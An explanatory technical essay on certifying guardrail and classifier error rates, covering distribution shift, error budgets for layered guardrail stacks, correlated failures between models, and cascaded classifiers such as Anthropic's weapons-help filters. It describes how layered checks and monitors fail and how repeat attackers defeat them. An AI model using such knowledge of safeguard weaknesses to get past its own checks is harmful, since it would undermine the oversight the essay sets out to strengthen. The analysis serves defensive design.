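With 179 served cases, a system can make up to 11 errors and still be certified for 90% precision at 95% confidence. A system with a true error rate of 5% makes 11 or fewer errors about 80% of the time.

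A company may also want a separate certificate for each tool, type of content or group of patients, with 95% confidence that all of them are true. These are the numbers of served cases it needs for each group to have an 80% chance of a certificate:

| Groups | True error rate | Served cases per group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
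| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Testing fifty groups instead of one requires only about two and a half times as many labelled cases per group, even though each test has to pass at a level of 0.001 instead of 0.05. An error rate close to the limit increases the number of cases much more, because it takes a huge sample to tell an error rate of 9% from one of 10%. A team with a mediocre classifier may therefore do better to improve it than to label more cases.

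Priye and colleagues measured, in four settings, the share of cases that such systems could serve under a certificate. In one, Alibaba's open language model Qwen2.5-14B chose and filled in calls to software tools. In another, a simple classifier decided which online comments to block.

| System | Certificates | Target 70% | Target 80% | Target 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | one overall | 100% | 79% | 17% |
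| Tool calls | one for each of 4 categories | 84% | 41% | 9% |
| Comment blocking | one overall | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Comment blocking | one for each of 5 categories | 100% | 91% | 85% |

The model got 83% of its tool calls right, so to reach 90% the system had to pick out a more reliable subset from a pool of only 753 calls. The test covered single calls, not long tasks in which an agent makes many. The other two systems, which classified skin lesions and recommended films, also served much less at the 90% target, 52% and 32% respectively, with one overall certificate.

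The comment results look good partly because the group built a pool in which 48.1% of comments were toxic. If only one comment in twenty were toxic, and the classifier's error rates on toxic and non-toxic comments stayed the same, a precision of 90% would fall to about 34%. The study also counts a block as correct whenever the comment was toxic, even if the classifier gave the wrong category.

When there are too few cases for every group, the company can merge groups. Priye and colleagues wrote a program to find the merger that serves the most traffic at a given number of certificates. In simulations with known error rates, it served 15.7 percentage points more traffic than balancing the size of the merged groups. With error rates estimated from data, the gain fell to 0.5 points, because the program picked mergers that looked good by chance. Using half of the planning data to propose mergers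 and the other half to choose among them raised the gain to 6.0 points. But merging groups in a random order did nearly as well, and the typical difference was zero.

They also tried dividing the 5% or 10% chance of a false certificate unequally among the groups. The total is unchanged, so the overall guarantee still holds. With estimated error rates, the unequal split gained 1.1 points on average and helped in 68% of simulations.

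Merging has a drawback that these figures leave out. A certificate for "refunds and password resets" doesn't show that the system is reliable on password resets alone. When the researchers forbade mergers across 18 broad topics in a test on sorting users' requests by task, certified coverage fell by 17 to 25 points. Even the methods that kept the topics separate gave automatic service to fewer than six of the 18 on average. The researchers recommend keeping legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate. This is sound advice, even if some of those groups then get no automatic service.

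### BranchDrive and the margin that rejects everything

A guardrail that blocks every request misses no harmful ones, so it passes any test that counts only misses. Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) report a real example in *BranchDrive*. For 606 moments in simulated driving, they recorded what happened when an expert driving program carried on and under twelve alternatives, such as braking hard or steering left. They trained a model to predict the results, including how close the car would come to other road users.

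The model chose fairly well among the options. Its choices averaged 0.570 on a score that combined distance, progress and comfort, compared with 0.536 for always following the expert. But its choices brought the car 3.3 centimetres closer to other road users on average, which broke a safety condition the group had set in advance.

Khanzada and colleagues then added a guard that allowed for the model's overestimates of distance. For each of 88 validation scenes, they took the largest overestimate among the twelve alternatives, and used roughly the 95th percentile of these 88 values as a safety margin. The margin was 7.544 metres, well over the length of a car. With it, the guard rejected every alternative in all 88 scenes, so the system always followed the expert and gained nothing from the model, a result they call "operationally vacuous".

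The margin covered the model's error for 99.62% of the alternatives and for every alternative in 95.45% of scenes. These figures match 1,052 of 1,056 alternatives and 84 of 88 scenes, so they appear to come from the same scenes that set the margin. If so, a result near 95% was almost guaranteed. The group makes no formal claim about coverage, but testing on new scenes would not have made the guard useful. A single margin for all scenes has to be wide enough for the hardest ones. A margin that varied with the scene, or a better model, might allow some manoeuvres in easy scenes. Anyone who reports a certificate should also report how much the guardrail still permits.

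### When the traffic changes

All the guarantees so far assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. The effect of a shift depends partly on what the certificate measures. If only the proportion of harmful requests changes, a certificate on the share of harmful requests missed still holds, but a certificate of precision may not, because precision depends on that proportion.

Priye and colleagues tested this with a system that sorts users' requests by task. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the tasks. The target precision was 90%. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, precision under the old settings fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration cases to match the new mixture raised it to 93.5%, but the system then served only 45.5% of requests. This reweighting used the exact change in the mixture, which a company would rarely know. With an estimate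 of the change, the system served 68.7% of requests at 86.7% precision, below the target.

They also simulated a change in which answers are correct, by turning some of the system's confident right answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting can't help because the requests are the same as before. When the change affected 5% of cases, new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests served. At 10%, the system got no certificate in any trial.

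Monitoring detected changes too slowly to make up for the gap. The monitor checked for changes at 40 points, with labels for 5% of the traffic. It caught a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

### Guarantees that survive a shift

Statisticians have found several ways to keep a guarantee when conditions change, each of which needs something else to be true or known.

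In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues assume that only the inputs have changed and that the designer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. They weight each calibration case by that ratio. In an experiment on aircraft wing noise, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 82.2% of the time after an artificial shift. Weighting brought this back to 90.8%. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of error.

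Weighting makes the sample effectively smaller. Suppose the shop has 1,000 labelled customers, 800 with old accounts and 200 with new ones, and new accounts grow to 80% of its traffic. Each new account then gets a weight of 4 and each old one a weight of 0.25. A common formula for the effective sample size gives

$$\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{3250} \approx 308$$

so the 1,000 cases are worth about 308. The shop can estimate the weights from unlabelled customers, but the exact guarantee then no longer applies. And if the shift has also changed how likely new accounts are to be impostors, the weights correct for the wrong thing.

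*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much the shift can raise the error rate, instead of correcting for it. The paper measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the cases are independent and each labelled case comes from a distribution within 0.02 of the new one, the error rate can exceed its limit by at most about 0.04. This holds for any kind of shift, including a change in how labels depend on inputs. But it loosens a limit of 1% to about 5%, and the designer has to justify the figure of 0.02 from outside knowledge. The bound can be much tighter if it compares only the distributions of the model's errors, rather than those of whole cases.

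Barber and colleagues also let the designer give older cases less weight, as long as the weights don't depend on the data. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the total weight never exceeds 99, however many cases the shop has collected. The method then can't certify a limit below 1%, even with no errors.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data, and adjust the system after every case instead. The system keeps a working limit $\alpha_t$, which it uses to set its next threshold, and updates it by

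$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed. With a target of 1% and $\gamma = 0.005$, the value they used, each error tightens the working limit by as much as 99 correct decisions loosen it. A larger $\gamma$ reacts faster but makes the threshold swing more. In their test on share prices, the adjusted forecasts stayed close to their target through the 2008 financial crisis, when unadjusted ones failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

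They prove that after $T$ cases the average error rate is within

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

of the target. With the settings above, this is about $199/T$. After 10,000 cases the average could still be as high as 3%, and it takes 199,000 cases to guarantee an average within a tenth of a percentage point of the target.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of cases. A guardrail could meet it and still make most of its errors in one bad week. The method also requires the right answer after every decision, which guardrails rarely get. The refund shop hears about only 20 of every 50 impostors it pays. If it used this method to limit wrong payments to 1% of customers, the 30 unreported cases would count as correct decisions and loosen the threshold. The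 recorded rate of wrong payments would settle at 1%, but the true rate would be 2.5%.

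## Dividing an error budget across a guardrail stack

A certificate can show that a guardrail meets a limit, but someone has to choose the limit first and work out how good each part needs to be. This gets harder when several guardrails check the same action, in sequence or in parallel, as a guardrail stack. An error budget is the rate of wrong permissions and wrong blocks that a company will tolerate from the whole stack, divided among its parts. A company can draw one up in five steps:

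1. Fix the tolerated rates of wrong permissions and wrong blocks.
2. List the combinations of predicate errors that can cause each.
3. Give every predicate and layer a maximum error rate that keeps those combinations within the totals.
4. Tighten these rates to leave a reserve for failures that layers share and for shift.
5. Decide in advance which measurement will trigger recalibration, and what the system will do in the meantime.

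### The refund agent's budget

Suppose the shop will accept one wrong payment in 10,000 refund requests, and 1% of requests are bad. Then 100 of the 10,000 requests are bad, and the stack can miss at most one of them, or 1%. The shop will also accept wrongly blocking 2% of good requests, or 198 of 9,900.

For step 2, engineers draw a fault tree. The unwanted event goes at the top, and below it go the errors that could cause it, joined by AND if all of them have to happen and by OR if any one is enough. These are the branches for a wrong payment under the rule `IdentityMatched AND NOT FraudSuspected AND AmountWithinLimit`:

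| Bad request | Errors that lead to payment |
| --- | --- |
| An impostor asks for money | false positive on IdentityMatched AND false negative on FraudSuspected |
| The real account holder makes a false claim | false negative on FraudSuspected |
| The amount is over the limit | false positive on AmountWithinLimit, because a record is wrong |
| Any of these | the agent reaches the payment system without passing the guardrail |

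An impostor has to get past two classifiers, but an account holder who lies about a missing parcel has to get past only one, because IdentityMatched is true for that customer. The tree for wrong blocks is simpler, since any single error that makes a condition false blocks a good request.

For a first allocation, assume that every bad request comes from an impostor and that the records are right. If the identity check and the fraud check each miss 10% of impostors, and their misses are independent, 1% of impostors get past both, which just meets the budget. Miss rates of 5% and 20% would also meet it, so the shop can set a lower miss rate for whichever classifier is easier to improve. If each check also blocks 1% of good requests, the stack blocks about 2% of them. A third check of the same quality would cut the misses to 0.1% but raise the wrong blocks to about 3%.

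This allocation goes over budget when some bad requests come from lying account holders, because only the fraud check can catch them. If they make 10 of the 100 bad requests, on average one of them gets paid, along with 0.9 of the 90 impostors. That makes 1.9 wrong payments, nearly twice the budget of one. To meet the budget, the shop would have to cut the fraud check's miss rate from 10% to about 5.3%.

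### The reserve

Now leave the account holders aside and suppose that the two checks share some of their failures. Let $q$ be each layer's miss rate and $\beta$ the fraction of its misses that come from a cause common to both layers. The stack's miss rate is then roughly

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

The left-hand term covers bad requests that get past both layers for the same reason, such as those that use a very good set of stolen details, and the other term covers those that happen to get past each layer separately.

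| Each layer misses | Shared fraction of misses | Stack misses | Wrong payments per 10,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | none | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | one tenth | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 15% | one tenth | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| 6.5% | one tenth | 1.0% | 1.0 |

The 15% row shows the effect of shift also raising each layer's miss rate by half. To stay within budget under both problems, each layer may miss 6.5% in use, and so only about 4.3% in testing before launch, which is less than half of what the allocation without a reserve allowed.

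Thresholds strict enough to reach 4.3% may block more than 2% of honest customers. If no pair of thresholds meets both limits, the shop needs a better classifier, a different kind of check (such as a code sent to the customer's phone) or a looser error budget. Finding this out on paper costs the shop much less than finding it out after launch.

A reserve of this size covers only moderate shift. The linear probe that Google DeepMind tested on long prompts went from missing 14% of harmful requests to missing 99%, and no sensible reserve would have covered that increase. The trigger in step 5 has to handle such cases.

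### Setting the trigger

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) describes a test of whether an error target met under one condition still holds under another. The example is software that finds cars in laser scans of the road. The target limits the share of wrong detections among those the software accepts, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung choose a threshold in clear weather, for instance, apply it unchanged in rain, and calculate an interval for the error rate there. The target is "applicable" in rain if the whole interval is below the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" otherwise.

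When each frame was treated as an independent case, thresholds missed their targets after moves from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, and between two separately trained detectors. Thresholds that did meet the target after a move rejected most of the correct detections. In rain, the AUC did not fall, so a company that monitored only ranking ability would have missed the failure.

But frames from one drive resemble each other. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their two datasets had enough sequences to show that any target was met, though no target clearly failed. The shop would face the same problem if it counted 50 similar requests from one fraudster as 50 cases. It would be prudent to treat "not determined" as a failure wherever the predicate's errors can cause wrong permissions.

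For the refund agent, the shop could run 300 planted bad requests through each layer every week and act if a layer misses more than 20. A layer that still misses 4.3% would exceed that limit by chance in about 2% of weeks, while one whose miss rate had risen to 10% would exceed it in about 97%. The shop could then ask every customer for a phone code until engineers had recalibrated the layer. Planted requests can't reveal a new kind of impostor that nobody thought to plant, so the shop also has to investigate a random sample of the refunds it pays.

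### Common causes

Reliability engineers call the formula above the beta-factor model. It is crude, because it assumes that a common cause defeats every layer at once and that all other failures are independent, but it does show that extra layers can't push the miss rate below $\beta q$. With $q$ at 10% and $\beta$ at one tenth, that floor is 1%, and adding a third layer lowers the stack's miss rate from 1.8% to about 1.1%.

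The shop can estimate $\beta$ by running both layers on the same bad requests. When each layer misses 100 out of 1,000, about 10 requests should get past both if the misses are independent, and about 18 if $\beta$ is one tenth. Testing the layers on different samples gives no information about $\beta$.

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the versions agree on. Software engineers once hoped that working separately would make the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and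 then ran on a million more.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. For some pairs, the excess was much larger. One program failed on 323 tests, and a program from the other university also failed on all 323, although independence would imply less than one joint failure. Many other pairs never failed together.

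About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They caution that the result might not extend to other programs, and they conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused the supporters of inaccuracies.

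Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started using language models to produce many versions of a program, which can now be done cheaply. A company can just as easily add a second language model to its guardrail stack, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 of them, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with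 no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying the second guard from another vendor therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different errors.

These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not estimates of $\beta$, because the shop needs to know how often both are wrong, and two guards that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" always agree when both are wrong. The percentages are still good evidence that different models tend to be misled in the same way, which makes a $\beta$ of zero hard to defend.

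Kim and colleagues also found that a language model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. If the shop has a language model label its audit sample, the count will omit frauds that fool both the guard and the judge, which are the shared failures most important to find.

A similar mistake can happen when the calculation is automated. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes software that combines the safety evidence for a system's components and blocks releases that break a policy. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, one rule the paper suggests as "conservative" gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, its score could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 (the Fréchet bounds), so the rule picks the most optimistic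 value.

### Budgets in functional safety

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and car brakes have used error budgets for decades. Their general standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. A function that acts only when something goes wrong may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100 at level 1, and between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000 at level 4. The refund stack's limit of 1% would put it on the border between levels 1 and 2.

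For hardware, engineers can calculate a failure rate from the parts, with an allowance for failures that share a cause. For software, the standard mostly prescribes how to develop it, because it assumes that programs fail from design mistakes rather than wear. A classifier fits neither approach well, because its code can run correctly and still give the wrong answer in 5% of cases.

A new edition of IEC 61508 is meant to address AI directly. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date, so the 2010 edition still applies. The draft published by BSI, the British standards body, covers some AI algorithms under the standard itself and requires others to meet a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, the draft of the hardware part introduces requirements on common-cause failures.

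The equivalent standard for cars is ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. They may split a demanding requirement between two redundant parts with lower ratings, provided the parts are sufficiently independent. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. The paper finds ISO 26262 unsuitable for perception because the standard calls for engineers to fix every error they identify, and a camera system will still miss some pedestrians however many errors they fix.

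Two newer documents fill part of the gap. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as a pedestrian the software fails to recognise. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024), covers AI in road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete function and its other parts.

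Werling and colleagues think the central problem, how to divide the tolerable risk for a whole vehicle into targets for its components, remains unsolved. ISO 21448 recommends doing this but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already done it.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how an error budget might be broken down for a stop-sign detector. It starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and divides this by the number of signs a car would pass over that distance to get a permitted miss rate per sign. The system's designers then consider how many camera frames show each sign, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how far away it must start braking. From these, they require the detector to identify the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A separate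 requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. The detector must also perform well over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

This is the right kind of reasoning, but Hawkins doesn't say how many misses are permitted, so a reader can't check that 95% follows. A per-frame rate also has the weakness of repeated checks described earlier, since a detector can be right in 95% of frames and still miss one sign in 20 in every frame where it appears.

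Werling and colleagues work through an error budget with numbers chosen for clarity, not realism. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. The group estimates their miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, so that a sensor with no observed misses is not assigned a rate of zero. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many.

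The whole saving comes from assuming independence, which the group does only for a first analysis. Suppose that all three sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because something hides that pedestrian until the last moment. The true failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, and the test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian.

### Mobileye's sensing budget

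Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, uses the same argument on a larger scale. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out the company's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, which cover safe distances and right of way, and proves that there are no collisions if all road users follow them. Like the proofs about guardrails, this one depends on accurate inputs, so the paper adds a budget for sensing errors.

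The target is at most one accident caused by such errors in a billion hours of driving. The paper divides the errors into misses, where the car mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and ghosts, where it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one and may brake hard in front of another car. Demonstrating directly that a car meets the target would take more than a billion hours of recorded driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

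Mobileye's solution is to build three subsystems with different technology and let the majority decide. The paper does not assume complete independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems, the probability that both make the same type of error is at most $c$ times what independence would imply. If each subsystem has a probability of at most $p$ for each type of error, the probability that the majority gets it wrong is at most

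$$6\,c\,p^2$$

The factor of 6 in the bound comes from multiplying three pairs of subsystems by two types of error. With $c = 1$ and $p$ at 1 in 100,000, the bound is 0.6 in a billion. The paper concludes that about 100,000 examples per subsystem would be enough.

The constant $c$ can be far larger than a modest safety margin. If two subsystems share a tenth of their failures, they fail together with a probability of about $0.1p$. Setting this equal to $cp^2$ gives $c = 0.1/p$, which is 10,000 when $p$ is 1 in 100,000. The bound then rises to 6 in a million, or 6,000 times the target. A test of 100,000 examples per subsystem would probably contain no joint failures, so it could not distinguish this value of $c$ from a modest one.

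The argument for a small $c$ is based on physics and is reasonable. Bad weather affects cameras much more than radar, and metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that it causes different types of error, because it makes cameras miss objects and makes lidar detect objects that aren't there. These physical differences are a much better reason to expect a small $c$ than the hope that two language models will disagree. But the argument leaves out causes of error unrelated to the sensors, such as a wrong map or a mistake in the shared software that combines their outputs.

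Mobileye now describes two subsystems, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, and calculates the probability of missing an object as the product of their miss rates. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* says that this reduces the data the company needs from millions of hours to tens of thousands. If the car reacts whenever either subsystem reports an object, the miss rates multiply but the false detections add up, as the refund agent's wrong blocks do.

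### Cascades

In the refund stack, every layer checks every request and any layer can block it. A cascade works differently. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one, much like the referral band with a second model in place of a person. If the system blocks only when both classifiers object, the two kinds of error swap places:

| | Any layer can block | Both stages must object |
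| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad requests missed | only those that both miss | those that either misses |
| Good requests blocked | those that either blocks | only those that both flag |

A cascade's designer should give the first classifier, which needs less computation than the second, a very small share of the miss budget and let it raise many false alarms, since each false alarm uses only some computing time. If the first classifier takes computing time $c_1$ per request, the second takes $c_2$, and a share $e$ of requests goes on to the second, the average computing time per request is $c_1 + e\,c_2$.

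Anthropic uses cascades to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses (older system) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
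| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The total is therefore $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, saves a lot. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial in December 2025. Of every million requests, it would pass on 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. The final decision uses a weighted average of the probe's score and the larger classifier's, so the probe still affects the outcome for requests it passes on.

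The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which was an increase of about 19 refusals across 5,000 conversations. They measured 0.073% for the older system themselves, and the drop from that figure is much smaller. Some of the refusals may also have been correct.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate of wrong refusals for a few people. The group found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of all requests. If working chemists sent one request in 1,000 but received half of the refusals, the system would refuse 25% of their requests. A budget for wrong blocks should therefore set separate limits for the groups most likely to be wrongly blocked.

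### When the numbers are guesses

The shop doesn't know its own $\beta$, and if it has never audited its refunds, it doesn't know how many requests are bad either. An error-budget figure such as "1.8 wrong payments per 10,000" then looks far more exact than it is.

The best reply is to replace the point estimates with intervals. Suppose the shop thinks that each layer misses 8% to 15% of bad requests, the layers share 5% to 30% of their misses, and 0.5% to 2% of requests are bad. The table varies one of these at a time and keeps the others at their baseline values, which are 10%, 10% and 1% respectively.

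| What varies | Range | Wrong payments per 10,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses per layer | 8% to 15% | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| Shared fraction | 5% to 30% | 1.4 to 3.5 |
| Bad requests | 0.5% to 2% | 0.9 to 3.6 |
| All three together | | 0.5 to 11 |

The shop can't claim to meet its limit of one, and no single measurement would settle whether it does. The interval of 0.5 to 11 is wider than it needs to be, because all three values are unlikely to be at their worst together. Werling and colleagues deal with this by giving each uncertain quantity a probability distribution and simulating the whole system many times.

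The shop would still be guessing at $\beta$ without a budget. If it tests each layer separately and multiplies the miss rates, it is assuming that $\beta$ is zero, which is a worse guess than one tenth.

### Failures too rare to count

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They add that building several versions of the software doesn't solve this, because experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates either.

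For the refund agent, this isn't much of a problem. As the previous section showed, a test with several hundred bad requests can confirm a 1% miss rate, and the shop can run that test on the whole stack without assuming that the layers fail independently. The shop can also track near misses, which are bad requests that only one layer catches. In the example with 10% misses and a shared tenth, both layers miss about 1.8 bad requests in every 10,000 requests, and only one layer catches about 16 others. A rise in near misses is an early warning, though they can't reveal a common cause that defeats both layers.

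The argument seems right about a target of one accident in a billion hours. Mobileye's budget is useful for design because it shows how reliable each subsystem would have to be if their failures were nearly independent, but it doesn't demonstrate that the finished car meets the target. A company in this position can reduce the harm from an undetected failure, for example by making the car drive more slowly where a pedestrian might step out, and it can widen the conditions of use gradually as evidence from the road accumulates. The shop has easier options, such as a low limit on automatic refunds or a two-day delay during which it can cancel a payment.

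### Attackers who choose their requests

A fraudster who finds a story that passes both checks will use it again and tell others, so the share of bad requests and the miss rate rise together. The misses also stop being independent, because fraudsters look for requests that defeat both layers. The budget, however, is based on bad requests being a steady 1% of traffic with an average chance of getting through.

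Even an unskilled fraudster can get past guardrails with a low average miss rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, a fraudster who made 50 attempts would have a 60% chance of getting paid at least once. A limit of three attempts would reduce that chance to about 5%.

The shop should therefore keep the budget for ordinary traffic and set a separate one for attackers that limits total losses rather than the error rate per request. It can hire people to attack the whole stack and record how much effort a success takes. Until they have tried, it should assume that anyone who beats one layer beats both. Most of the protection can then come from exact predicates, such as limits on refund attempts per account and on the total paid out per day. If the shop stops automatic refunds once they reach 5,000 dollars in a day, a fraudster who fools both classifiers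 every time can take at most that much before a person has to review the requests.
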